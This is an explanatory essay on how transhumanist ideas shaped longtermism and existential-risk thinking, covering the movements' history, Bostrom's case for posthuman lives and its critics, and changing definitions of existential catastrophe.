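# Transhumanist Ideas in Longtermism and in Planning for the World After AGI

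## What transhumanism and longtermism claim, and who belonged to both

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Transhumanism took its modern form in the late 1980s and 1990s, around a magazine, an email list and a few small societies. Longtermism got its name at Oxford in 2017. Several people helped to build both. In the 1990s, transhumanists discussed ideas such as superintelligent machines, minds that run on computers and space settlement. These ideas now appear in moral philosophy and in plans for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

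### The views and their defining texts

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the wish to exceed human limits from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* through the Enlightenment to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, helped to organise the movement he describes, so this is a participant's account. He credits the first definition in the modern sense to Max More, who had moved from Britain to California. More restated that definition, which he dated to 1990, in *Re: Definitions for Transhumanism*, a 1998 message to the movement's email list. Under that definition, a transhumanist philosophy seeks to use science and technology to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form and human limitations". This process would eventually produce posthumans, beings with at least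 one central capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any present human can reach.

More's version of transhumanism, extropianism, was narrower. He and his collaborators coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. His principles included boundless expansion, dynamic optimism and "spontaneous order", the last of which gave the movement its libertarian character. More later replaced spontaneous order with "open society". People could be transhumanists without sharing these politics, and Bostrom and the utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association partly for them and partly to make the subject academically respectable.

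Existential-risk studies developed within that second, more academic wing. Researchers ask which events could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, how likely each event is, and what would make it less likely. The field's founding text is a 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

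Effective altruism began with charity. Its adherents use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then act on what they find. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, wanted a concept "endorsable by or useful to many different moral views", and his definition does not mention technology or the distant future.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, also introduced the word "longtermism". Before 2017, people who cared about the far future mostly described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk. In *‘Longtermism’*, MacAskill (2019) thought this a poor label, partly because someone who believes extinction is likely this century has reason to prevent it for the sake of people now alive, whatever they think about the far future. Someone devoted to the far future might also prefer to work on values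 or political institutions before these become fixed.

He first defined longtermism as the view that long-run effects are the most important determinant of the value of what we do now. He later called that view "strong longtermism" and used "longtermism" for the milder view that making the distant future go better is *a* key moral priority today. Strong longtermists hold that it is *the* key priority. He made the change partly because he expected most people to find the milder claim attractive and many to resist the stronger one. The milder definition has stuck. In the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism almost exactly as he does.

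The standard text for the strong claim is *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which MacAskill wrote with Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher. It limits the claim to the most important decisions that people face today. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts a surprisingly long time from now, say 100 years. They judge options by the value that can be expected at the time of choosing, regardless of how things turn out. They call this thesis about how good the options are "axiological", and they make a parallel "deontic" claim about what people ought to do.

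### Whose well-being counts

How much a vast future matters depends heavily on a dispute in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who exist only because of our choice. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how our choices affect people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

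Suppose ten people are alive, each with a lifetime well-being of 50, and they can fund only one of two programmes. The first would provide a medicine that raises each person's well-being to 60. The second would remove a hazard that will never hurt them but would otherwise make them the last generation. If they remove it, ninety more people will be born, each with a well-being of 50.

| Programme | Gain on the total view | Gain on the person-affecting view |
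|---|---|---|
| Medicine for the living | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Removing the hazard | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | 0 |

On the total view the ten should go after the hazard even if the attempt has only a 3% chance of working, because 3% of 4,500 is 135. Put ninety billion births in place of ninety, and a chance of one in ten billion is enough. Most of the arithmetic in longtermist writing has this shape: a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number of lives that might otherwise never begin. On the person-affecting view there is nothing to multiply. (A person-affecting theorist would still want the hazard gone if it also threatened to kill the ten.)

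The two views agree again when the choice doesn't affect how many people will exist. If the ninety people will be born whatever happens, a programme that lifts each of them from 50 to 60 is worth 900 on either view. Greaves and MacAskill take this approach too. As Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, they accept that philosophers dispute whether adding good lives is good in itself, and argue that one can instead improve how well people live if the future population turns out to be large. But big policies alter who meets whom and when, so a different ninety people would probably be born under the programme, and no particular person would be better off for it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and the classic treatment is Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

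Parfit was not writing as a transhumanist, and Bostrom's history places his book among works of academic philosophy that help clarify the transhumanist programme. So transhumanists and longtermists both got from a philosopher outside their groups the moral premise that does most to make the far future important.

### People and institutions, 1988 to 2024

The dates of the transhumanist groups in the chronology below come from Bostrom. The fullest account of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group he directed, is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked there almost from the start and warns that his history "will not be unbiased". *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), by the journalist Tom Ough, gives an outsider's view and draws on interviews with both the institute's admirers and its critics.

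| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* magazine |
| 1992 | More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute; by the mid-1990s its email list, the Extropians' list, introduces many people to transhumanism |
| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association, home of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* |
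| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2002 | Bostrom's paper on existential risk appears in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the FHI with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin |
| 2009 | Toby Ord and MacAskill meet and start Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities |
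| 2011 | Seventeen people vote to name a new umbrella body the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2017 | MacAskill proposes the word "longtermism" |
| April 2024 | Oxford closes the FHI |
| Mid-2024 | Forethought, a research group on the transition to superintelligent AI, begins work |

Bostrom appears in more of this table than anyone else. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, was a regular on the Extropians' list, contributed to the World Transhumanist Association's founding documents and joined the FHI in January 2006. The economist Robin Hanson, another regular on the list, became a research associate of the institute. He also took over *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the FHI had helped to start in 2006 and from which the rationalist forum LessWrong grew. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was also on the list, spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic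 risks and later wrote a paper with Bostrom. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the case for molecular nanotechnology and whom Ough also counts as an Extropian, joined the FHI in 2011.

The institute's first major project, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, suited that background. By 2010 the work on cognitive enhancement was ending, and the staff stayed on to study other subjects. Sandberg recalls that the likely effect of cognitive enhancement over the next few years had come to look small compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI.

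Ord came by a different route, which Ough traces to an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer: if you would ruin a coat to save a drowning child, you should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. According to *History of effective altruism*, sixty-four people joined Giving What We Can in its first year, and the original concern was poverty in the developing world. But Ord was also one of Bostrom's early hires at the FHI, and by 2005 he was already arguing for a transhumanist conclusion, in a paper he wrote with Bostrom defending cognitive enhancement.

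MacAskill was a graduate student when he met Ord in 2009, and he became interested in the far future through his interest in charity. Neither he nor Greaves helped found the transhumanist societies of the 1990s. Ough names Parfit, the economist John Broome and Bostrom as the thinkers to whom longtermism owes most. Of these three, only Bostrom was a transhumanist organiser.

From about 2010, the FHI and effective altruism influenced each other. Sandberg says that effective altruists took from the FHI a concern with existential risk and humanity's place in the universe, while the institute learned from them to pick topics where its work would make the most difference. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, became the FHI's most important funder and granted it £13.3 million in 2018. After the FHI closed, some of the same people came together again at Forethought, which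 MacAskill founded with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar and which names the FHI as an inspiration. Ord was working there by 2025.

### Three kinds of descent

The claim that longtermism "comes from" transhumanism can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that some of the same people worked on both, that longtermist authors took a definition, passage or argument from earlier transhumanist writing, or that a longtermist conclusion fails without an earlier transhumanist premise.

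Membership and employment records show who belonged to both movements, but showing that one borrowed from the other requires comparing texts. The borrowing is sometimes very clear. MacAskill's 2019 explanation of "existential risk" uses Bostrom's 2002 wording almost unchanged. But similar wording is not always borrowed. The blog post *A Name for a Movement?* quotes Yudkowsky using the phrase "effective altruist" on *Overcoming Bias* in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote. *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* reproduces the voters' shortlist, which included "effective" alongside "rational", "optimal" and "hardcore", so they may well have arrived at the phrase by themselves.

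Shared members don't show that strong longtermism depends on transhumanism. Bostrom was an Extropian, and Greaves and MacAskill cite his 2003 paper on the value of settling space as a precedent for their own, which establishes overlap and some borrowing. The test for dependence is whether their conclusion still holds without the old transhumanist expectation that our descendants will spread through space and run minds on computers.

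Greaves and MacAskill in effect ran the test. Their main estimate, which allows for both developments, is that at least 10²⁴ beings are still to come. They also use a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, for which they set the probability of each development to zero and count only lives on Earth. Their benchmark is malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics is worth 0.02 lives, slightly less than the nets, and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids is worth 0.00003. Only work on the safety of superintelligent AI still exceeds the benchmark, at 100 lives per $100.

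Without space settlement or digital minds, the conclusion therefore depends on only one of the three options, preventing an AI catastrophe. That option is also the least well supported, since Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of such cases. On those assumptions, the spending beats malaria nets by a factor of 4,000. If the two guesses are jointly too generous by more than that factor, none of the three options beats the nets without space settlement or digital minds.

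Overlapping membership is not enough to show that longtermism is transhumanism rebranded, because Bostrom's biography would be the same whatever the calculations showed. The calculations do show a more limited dependence on transhumanist ideas. In its restricted form, the longtermist argument does not require posthumans, starships or uploaded minds. It does require the prospect of superintelligence, which transhumanists were discussing when few academics would. As Greaves and MacAskill first set it out, the argument also requires the total view, which transhumanists did not invent.

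## Posthuman flourishing: the good that enhanced lives are said to contain

Transhumanists wanted to exceed the limits of human life because they expected something better beyond them. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner counts the desirability of becoming posthuman among the movement's key premises. He opens with Nick Bostrom's essay defending that premise.

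In that essay, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom counts someone as posthuman if new technology takes at least one of three capacities far past today's human maximum. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition includes memory, reasoning, attention and special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed vigorous for 300 years would therefore qualify. Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, would not, because she had lost much of her vigour long before her death.

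Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good for those who live them, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched. He sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost, how dangerous it would be and what it would do to society, so even if both claims are true, trying to become posthuman may still be a bad idea.

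### From small gains to large ones

The argument starts from what people already want. They pay for medical research and air bags, and they demand higher wages for dangerous work. When they say that they would not care to live very long, Bostrom doubts that they mean it. In one survey only 27% wished to live to 100 or more, yet 64% of the same respondents said that reaching such an age would be worth a lifetime of careful diet, exercise and no smoking. (The pollsters had told people to answer the earlier question from their own expectations of old age, so gloom about failing health may explain part of the gap.)

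He puts more trust in what old people say about their own lives. Researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much life they would give up for excellent health. About 41% would give up none, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Able-bodied people often say they would rather die than be paraplegic, while most paraplegics find their lives worth living. Similarly, a clear-headed 90-year-old is a better judge of life at 90 than a 20-year-old is.

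The evidence for cognition is thinner. Bostrom has the impression that gifted people want to improve their gifts at least as much as others do. A little more musicality does not seem to matter less to a musician, in the way that a hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He offers this as anecdotal evidence and admits that the desire may have come first, leading people to work to acquire the skill.

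If every gain within the present human range is worth having, it would be odd for gains to lose their value exactly where that range happens to end. Bostrom knows of no such threshold. He supports extrapolating beyond the human range with a parable about a tribe in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and reasons that so much land must hold something valuable. The range of lives open to posthumans is likewise far larger than ours, which makes it likely that some of them are splendid. Bostrom claims no more than this. But a larger range also has room for lives worse than ours, and its size doesn't show which changes would lead to better ones.

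Last, becoming posthuman can benefit a person only if that person survives the change. Joe Bloggs might agree that Joseph Haydn had the better life and still gain nothing from being turned into Haydn, since Bloggs would no longer exist. Bostrom thinks a person can survive becoming posthuman. In his view, this is clearest when the change is gradual, adds capacities without removing old ones, and as a whole fits the person's own life story; when the person freely chooses each step and can still use the old capacities; and when memories, many basic desires and many relationships persist.

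The bioethicist Walter Glannon objected that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans do not extend that far. Bostrom replies that plans can, and that better memory would solve the other problem. He adds that the objection would also imply that growing up is bad for a child, which nobody believes, since adults do not remember infancy and infants have no plans for adulthood.

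Bostrom's strongest argument is the comparison with childhood, but it is weaker than it looks, because a small child has few settled projects to lose, while an adult may have a marriage, a vocation and a faith. Bostrom allows for this with the example of Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to become posthuman. For him, the change could be bad overall. The essay has no data on how many people resemble him.

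### The reversal test

In an earlier companion argument, *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a study in which researchers offered two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one without, the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred what they had, and under 6% chose the other group's arrangement.

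A critic might think that a safe and affordable treatment that raised the average score on today's intelligence tests from 100 to 105 would do more harm than good, because people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons. In the reversal test, the critic also considers a treatment that would lower the average to 95. If the critic rejects that too, as almost anyone would, they must believe that 100 is a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible averages can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one, and the critic needs to give a reason for thinking that it is.

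There is sometimes a good reason to leave a human trait as it is. Evolution has probably set the ratio of heart size to body size about right, and making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, vehicles and doorways for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord think that neither evolution nor the disruption of change is a good reason to keep intelligence at its current level. Large brains need a lot of energy, which was a disadvantage when food was scarce, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, but supermarkets and caesarean sections have relaxed both constraints. Evolution also favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make their lives better.

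A second thought experiment, the double reversal test, addresses critics who appeal to the risks or difficulties of the transition. A poison gets into the water supply and will lower average intelligence from 100 to 95. Doctors give everyone a gene therapy that permanently adds five points, which keeps the average at 100. Years later the poison starts to clear, and the average will rise to 105 unless somebody puts more poison in the water. Since nobody would do that, a population at 105 must be acceptable, even with the risks and adjustments included. It is then hard to see why the therapy would have been a mistake if there had never been any poison.

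This is a good argument for a five-point increase, but it proves less about posthumans. It deals only with consequences, so it does not answer someone who thinks redesigning people is wrong in itself. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, contends that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they supposed. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the verdict becomes less definite as the change gets larger, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to have an optimum inside it. They respond by repeating the poison story many times, with the average five points higher after each round, and challenging the critic to say where to stop. But the increases could eventually go too far even if the critic cannot say at which round.

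Bostrom and Ord also give safety as a reason for enhancement, since cleverer people might be better at foreseeing and averting threats to humanity. This reason doesn't depend on how good enhanced lives would be, so it applies even to someone who has no wish to be posthuman.

### A letter from the far side

Someone could accept every step so far and still not feel that a posthuman life would be worth wanting. Bostrom tried to supply that feeling in his fictional *Letter from Utopia* (2008, revised 2020), in which a posthuman writes to a present-day human and signs off as "Your Possible Future Self". The writer speaks for a whole society. Some of its members are possible futures of people now living, while others are possible futures of children not yet born or artificial persons whom somebody might one day build. None of them will exist unless the readers act, so the writer pleads for help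 in bringing them into being.

The writer urges three transformations, which match the three capacities in the essay. The first is to secure life by attacking the causes of early death, above all ageing, and eventually by moving minds to "more durable media". The second is to expand cognition beyond that of any human genius. The third is to elevate well-being by removing suffering and making possible pleasures that no human has felt. The writer says that these transformations require technology, and that neither meditation nor an act of parliament will achieve them.

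Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* barely describes posthuman life. Its narrator asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, then says that this moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* offers a reason for this vagueness. It compares us to chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendship, and suggests that we may be just as unable to understand posthuman lives. If the best posthuman experiences need brains that we lack, no accurate account of them could mean much to us. A writer can at most remind us how much better the best hour of our lives was than an ordinary afternoon, and say that experience can keep improving in the same direction.

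The letter makes two appeals that need different moral premises. The first offers the living reader a better life, which matters on any view. The second, on behalf of artificial persons, requires that existing be better for them than never existing, or that the world be better for having them in it. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept the first appeal and still see no reason to create the artificial persons. On the total view, their absence is a loss whose size depends on how many of them there could be.

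The posthuman also warns that pursuing Utopia may bring out the worst in people, and recommends that they go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it right.

### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky started from a different problem, the objection critics of life extension often raise that very long lives would be boring. LessWrong's page on *Fun Theory* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that conservatives treat endless boredom as a knockdown argument against "all transhumanism". If no one can describe a future anyone would want to live in, people may also lose the will to work for one. In the winter of 2008–2009 Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on what would keep long and capable lives worth living, and condensed them into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for futurists and novelists.

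Much of the advice concerns the fit between a mind and its surroundings. People need novelty, and how much they need depends on how fast they generalise from what they have seen. A cleverer person gets bored sooner but can also take on challenges that were once out of reach. Intelligence should therefore grow fast enough for people to make sense of their old experiences, but slowly enough for them to get used to being cleverer. A better world would replace drudgery with harder and more interesting work rather than eliminate work, because making life easier does not always improve it, just as making a video game easier does not always improve the game. People should be able to do things with their own brains, bodies and tools that they understand, and they should become stronger over time. Their lives should also have long-term consequences, so that they form a story rather than a series of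 excellent games.

The letter presents the growth of pleasure as a great good in itself, but Yudkowsky is wary of focusing on any single good. LessWrong's page makes the same point about "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, which would produce bliss but remove love, learning, challenge and everything else that people value. Yudkowsky also thinks altering minds is much riskier than altering their environment, so he would try the environment first and leave the letter's weeding of the "neuronal soil" until late.

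Yudkowsky also holds that humans should not have to live and act alongside vastly superior minds, because most people dislike being overshadowed. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, for example, the children matter less once the lion Aslan can do everything. Yudkowsky thinks designers should either change people so that they do not mind being unnecessary or keep the superior minds well away from them.

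These design principles are drawn from fiction, psychology and introspection, and they are untested on lives that last for centuries. They partly answer the boredom objection by showing that it assumes a fixed stock of amusements and a mind that outgrows them. Unlike the argument from ever greater capacities, they would also give someone grounds to reject a proposed utopia as dull.

### When nothing needs doing

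Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the situation that Yudkowsky had wanted designers to avoid. It assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well. In this imagined world, machines can do everything better than people can, so human effort serves no practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental". People can also reshape their own nature as they please. Bostrom asks what would then give a life its point.

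The book is written as a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, with interruptions from students and a blackout. In a review, Hammerton (2024) finds it playful and in places bloated, and notes that it has no central thesis or ordinary conclusion. The letter, by contrast, shows no doubt about which future to aim for.

Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines have taken over all paid work. He answers this with a culture of leisure, in which schools and customs prepare people for art, sport, conversation, nature and games. Agatonović (2025) is less comfortable with this, since work has traditionally been one way people realise themselves. "Deep redundancy" also removes the usual reasons for what people do in their own time, though they can still do it. Someone who exercises to stay fit could have tiny robots condition the body overnight. Someone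 who studies to learn a language could have an AI edit it into the brain.

Deep redundancy exposes an assumption in Bostrom's earlier essay. In 2008 he stipulated that posthumans would live in a society with opportunities "broadly analogous" to those in ours. He answered the worry that old challenges would become trivial for them by saying that they could take on harder ones, and he expected them to finish their projects better and more reliably than we do. In the later book, a machine can do the harder projects too. Greater capacities don't solve this problem, because it comes from superintelligent AI and would affect enhanced and unenhanced people equally.

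Bostrom is still optimistic. According to Hammerton, he thinks lives in a solved world could contain enough pleasure and beauty that these might make up for a shortage of meaning. AI could also design tasks that stretch people's enhanced abilities, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which the inhabitants of a solved world could hardly manage. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure compensates for how much lost meaning, and does not defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals.

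Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review: Deep Utopia* that engineers who can edit brains could give people as strong a sense of meaning as they like, so nobody need feel bored or empty. The remaining fear is that this feeling would be mistaken and the happiness a form of cheating. Whether one shares the fear depends on whether one thinks well-being consists only in how life feels or also in what one really does. The 2008 essay was meant to be compatible with either view, but the two views lead to different conclusions about life in a post-instrumental world.

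### Goods that depend on limits

Some philosophers think the problem arises well before machines do everything. In her 1990 essay *Transcending Humanity*, Martha Nussbaum considers Odysseus, who turns down immortality with the goddess Calypso to go home to his ageing wife. She argues that courage requires risking something and athletic excellence requires striving against the body's limits, so a being that could not die or fail would have little use for either. Bostrom replies that a posthuman could still be vulnerable, dependent and limited. This is a fair but partial answer. A long healthspan is not immortality, and a mountaineer with 800 years ahead has more to lose than one with 40. But the reply implies that some limits are worth keeping, and Bostrom's definition of a posthuman doesn't help us decide which.

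Nicholas Agar's objection in *Humanity's End* (2010) is harder to answer. Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind, because he thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species and not for another. A posthuman may flourish as a posthuman while having lost what a human had reason to care about. Bostrom discusses a version of this objection, that becoming a rhododendron does a clover no good. He replies that a plant has interests only in a metaphorical sense, while people have interests in what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions. This answers the clover example, but Agar can accept it, since people mostly care about the people and pursuits they already have. The strength of his objection then depends on whether those attachments would survive, which they might not if one's friends and family did not change at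 the same pace.

Competition could lead people to give up parts of human nature without anyone choosing the overall result. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala lists human universals such as jokes, mourning, marriage and music, and argues that people will be tempted to shed them as technology loosens the constraints that made them useful. Those who refuse may have to compete with people who have shed them. Bostrom's essay excluded social objections like this one from the start.

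### Dignity

Conservatives who opposed enhancement in the early 2000s spoke more often of dignity. Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on an essential quality shared by all human beings, which he called Factor X, and that biotechnology might destroy it. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Leon Kass chaired under George W. Bush, raised many doubts about longer lives in its report *Beyond Therapy*. It asked whether lifespans had already grown too much, but declined to favour shortening them. Bostrom and Ord thought the council had come close to applying the reversal test to its own position but had dropped the subject too soon.

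Bostrom (2005) answers in *In defense of posthuman dignity* that dignity need not belong only to humans. If the concept were broad enough to include posthumans, they and ordinary humans could respect one another. This counters the claim that posthumans must be degraded creatures. It is a weaker reply to Fukuyama's political worry that enhanced people might stop treating others as equals, because philosophers can show that both groups deserve the same respect but cannot ensure that the stronger group will give it.

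### Judging what nobody has experienced

The case for posthuman life relies heavily on the judgment of people with relevant experience, such as old people on old age and gifted people on their gifts, but nobody has yet lived as a posthuman. Bostrom therefore uses analogies, such as a child who cannot see why adults value romantic love so much. He and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, with no inkling of music or literature. In both cases we know that the change was for the better because we live with the result. The analogies show that ignorance of a good is no evidence against it, but they cannot show that posthuman life would contain such goods.

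Yudkowsky adds in *Eutopia is Scary* that a better future would make us uncomfortable because it is better. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, similarly observes in *Visualizing Utopia* that the further an imagined utopia departs from the present, the more perfect and the more frightening it sounds. Both may well be right, but terrible futures would frighten us too, so we cannot tell from our alarm whether a future is good or terrible.

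Waiting to ask posthumans would not settle the question either, because a technology that can raise someone's well-being can also raise their opinion of the technology. A wirehead would praise wireheading. Gradual change is the best available safeguard. If each step is small, the people who have just taken it still remember life before it, and those who have not yet taken it can question them and decide to stop. This helps with the early steps and is a reason to take them slowly, but each new group judges by slightly different standards from the last.

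This doubt weakens the strong longtermist case less than the transhumanist one. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give a future life the same weight as a life saved by malaria nets today, and add nothing for the greater joys a posthuman might have. Their argument can therefore hold even if our descendants are no happier than we are, while the argument in Bostrom's letter requires them to be happier.

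## Existential risk: from losing posthumanity to losing humanity's potential

If posthuman lives could be as good as Bostrom hoped, then a world where nobody can ever live one has lost something enormous, even if everyone in it is safe and well fed. Bostrom's concept of existential risk reflected this from the start, since it covered the loss of our potential as well as extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorted possible disasters mostly by whether our descendants become posthuman, and in what form. Neither his 2013 definition nor Toby Ord's 2020 one contains the word "posthuman". The change affects whether some futures count as existential catastrophes, though fewer than the new wording suggests.

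### Three definitions

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He took "bang" and "whimper" from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper rather than a bang. In a crunch, human life continues but can never become posthuman.

A crunch need not hurt anyone. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, secures its power with surveillance or mind control, and permanently stops progress towards a posthuman level. His example was *Brave New World*, by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, in which most of the citizens are content. A crunch would also occur if the transition proved too difficult. Because Bostrom defined failing to develop advanced technology as a disaster, he could conclude that we would have no chance of avoiding disaster without technology.

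Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) still included posthumanity as one of four broad scenarios, alongside extinction, recurrent collapse and plateau. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced posthumanity with technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It need not send out self-replicating space probes, redesign human biology, emulate brains or build superintelligent minds, but it could do so easily and quickly if it chose.

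Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he classifies catastrophes by what becomes locked in. In a later chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he states explicitly that the destruction must be irrevocable.

| Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bang:** intelligent life goes extinct in a sudden disaster | **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before technological maturity | **Extinction:** a world without humans |
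| **Crunch:** human life continues but can never become posthuman | **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, collapses repeatedly or stays on a plateau | **Unrecoverable collapse:** a world without civilisation |
| **Shriek:** posthumanity arrives, but as a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | **Unrecoverable dystopia:** civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value |
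| **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value | **Flawed realisation**, if the decline was bound to happen from the start; otherwise **subsequent ruination** | No separate class |

Technological maturity, unlike posthumanity, depends on what our descendants can do rather than what they are. People who could enhance themselves but prefer to stay as they are have reached it, and so has a civilisation of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent whatever it lacked. In 2002 it was unclear whether such machines counted as posthuman, because Bostrom described posthumans as beings that we might become, but allowed in a footnote that a superintelligence might count as a form of posthumanity.

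Much of the transhumanist content remained after the rewording. Since maturity includes the ability to redesign human biology, a civilisation that can never acquire this ability has stagnated. Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Ord's list has no obvious place for a plateau. A civilisation that stops developing has not collapsed, and if its people are happy it is hardly a dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers Ord's definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. That is fair to their one-sentence definitions, but their lists of classes differ in how they treat a happy plateau.

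### Hard cases

| Future | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable, happy civilisation that can never enhance itself | Catastrophe (crunch) | Catastrophe (permanent stagnation) | Depends on what its potential was |
| A stable, happy civilisation that could enhance itself and chooses not to | Not while the choice stays open | Not while the choice stays open | Not while the choice stays open |
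| Flourishing AI in place of humans | Not unless it realises only a narrow band of what is desirable | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe if the AIs are moral agents |
| A global ban on advanced AI that nobody can ever lift | Catastrophe if people need AI to become posthuman | Probably a catastrophe (permanent stagnation) | Depends on what the ban rules out |
| A long ban that later generations can lift | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |

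The happy plateau is the most awkward case for Bostrom. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, observe that on his account a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology are both existential catastrophes. They expect many people to find this grouping strange. Bostrom could answer that putting both in one category doesn't settle how bad each is, and he does deny that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. But most of the criticism stands, because he also calls the other three classes comparable in seriousness to extinction. He does think such a plateau is unlikely to last, since over a long enough period a civilisation would probably either advance towards maturity or collapse.

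Ord's verdict depends on how ambitious a future counts as humanity's potential. The opening of *The Precipice* describes heights of flourishing that nobody can imagine today and trillions of years to explore billions of worlds. If humanity's potential includes all this, people permanently confined to Earth have lost most of it, but they have lost little if a long and happy life on one planet would be enough.

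A civilisation that has the technology and declines to use it does not count as stagnating. It could still count as a flawed realisation, but only if the flaw were irremediable, which it isn't while people can change their minds. If they bind all their descendants to the same choice, whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much value the descendants forgo. Someone who holds the total view may well think that a small population on one planet forgoes nearly all the value humanity could have achieved.

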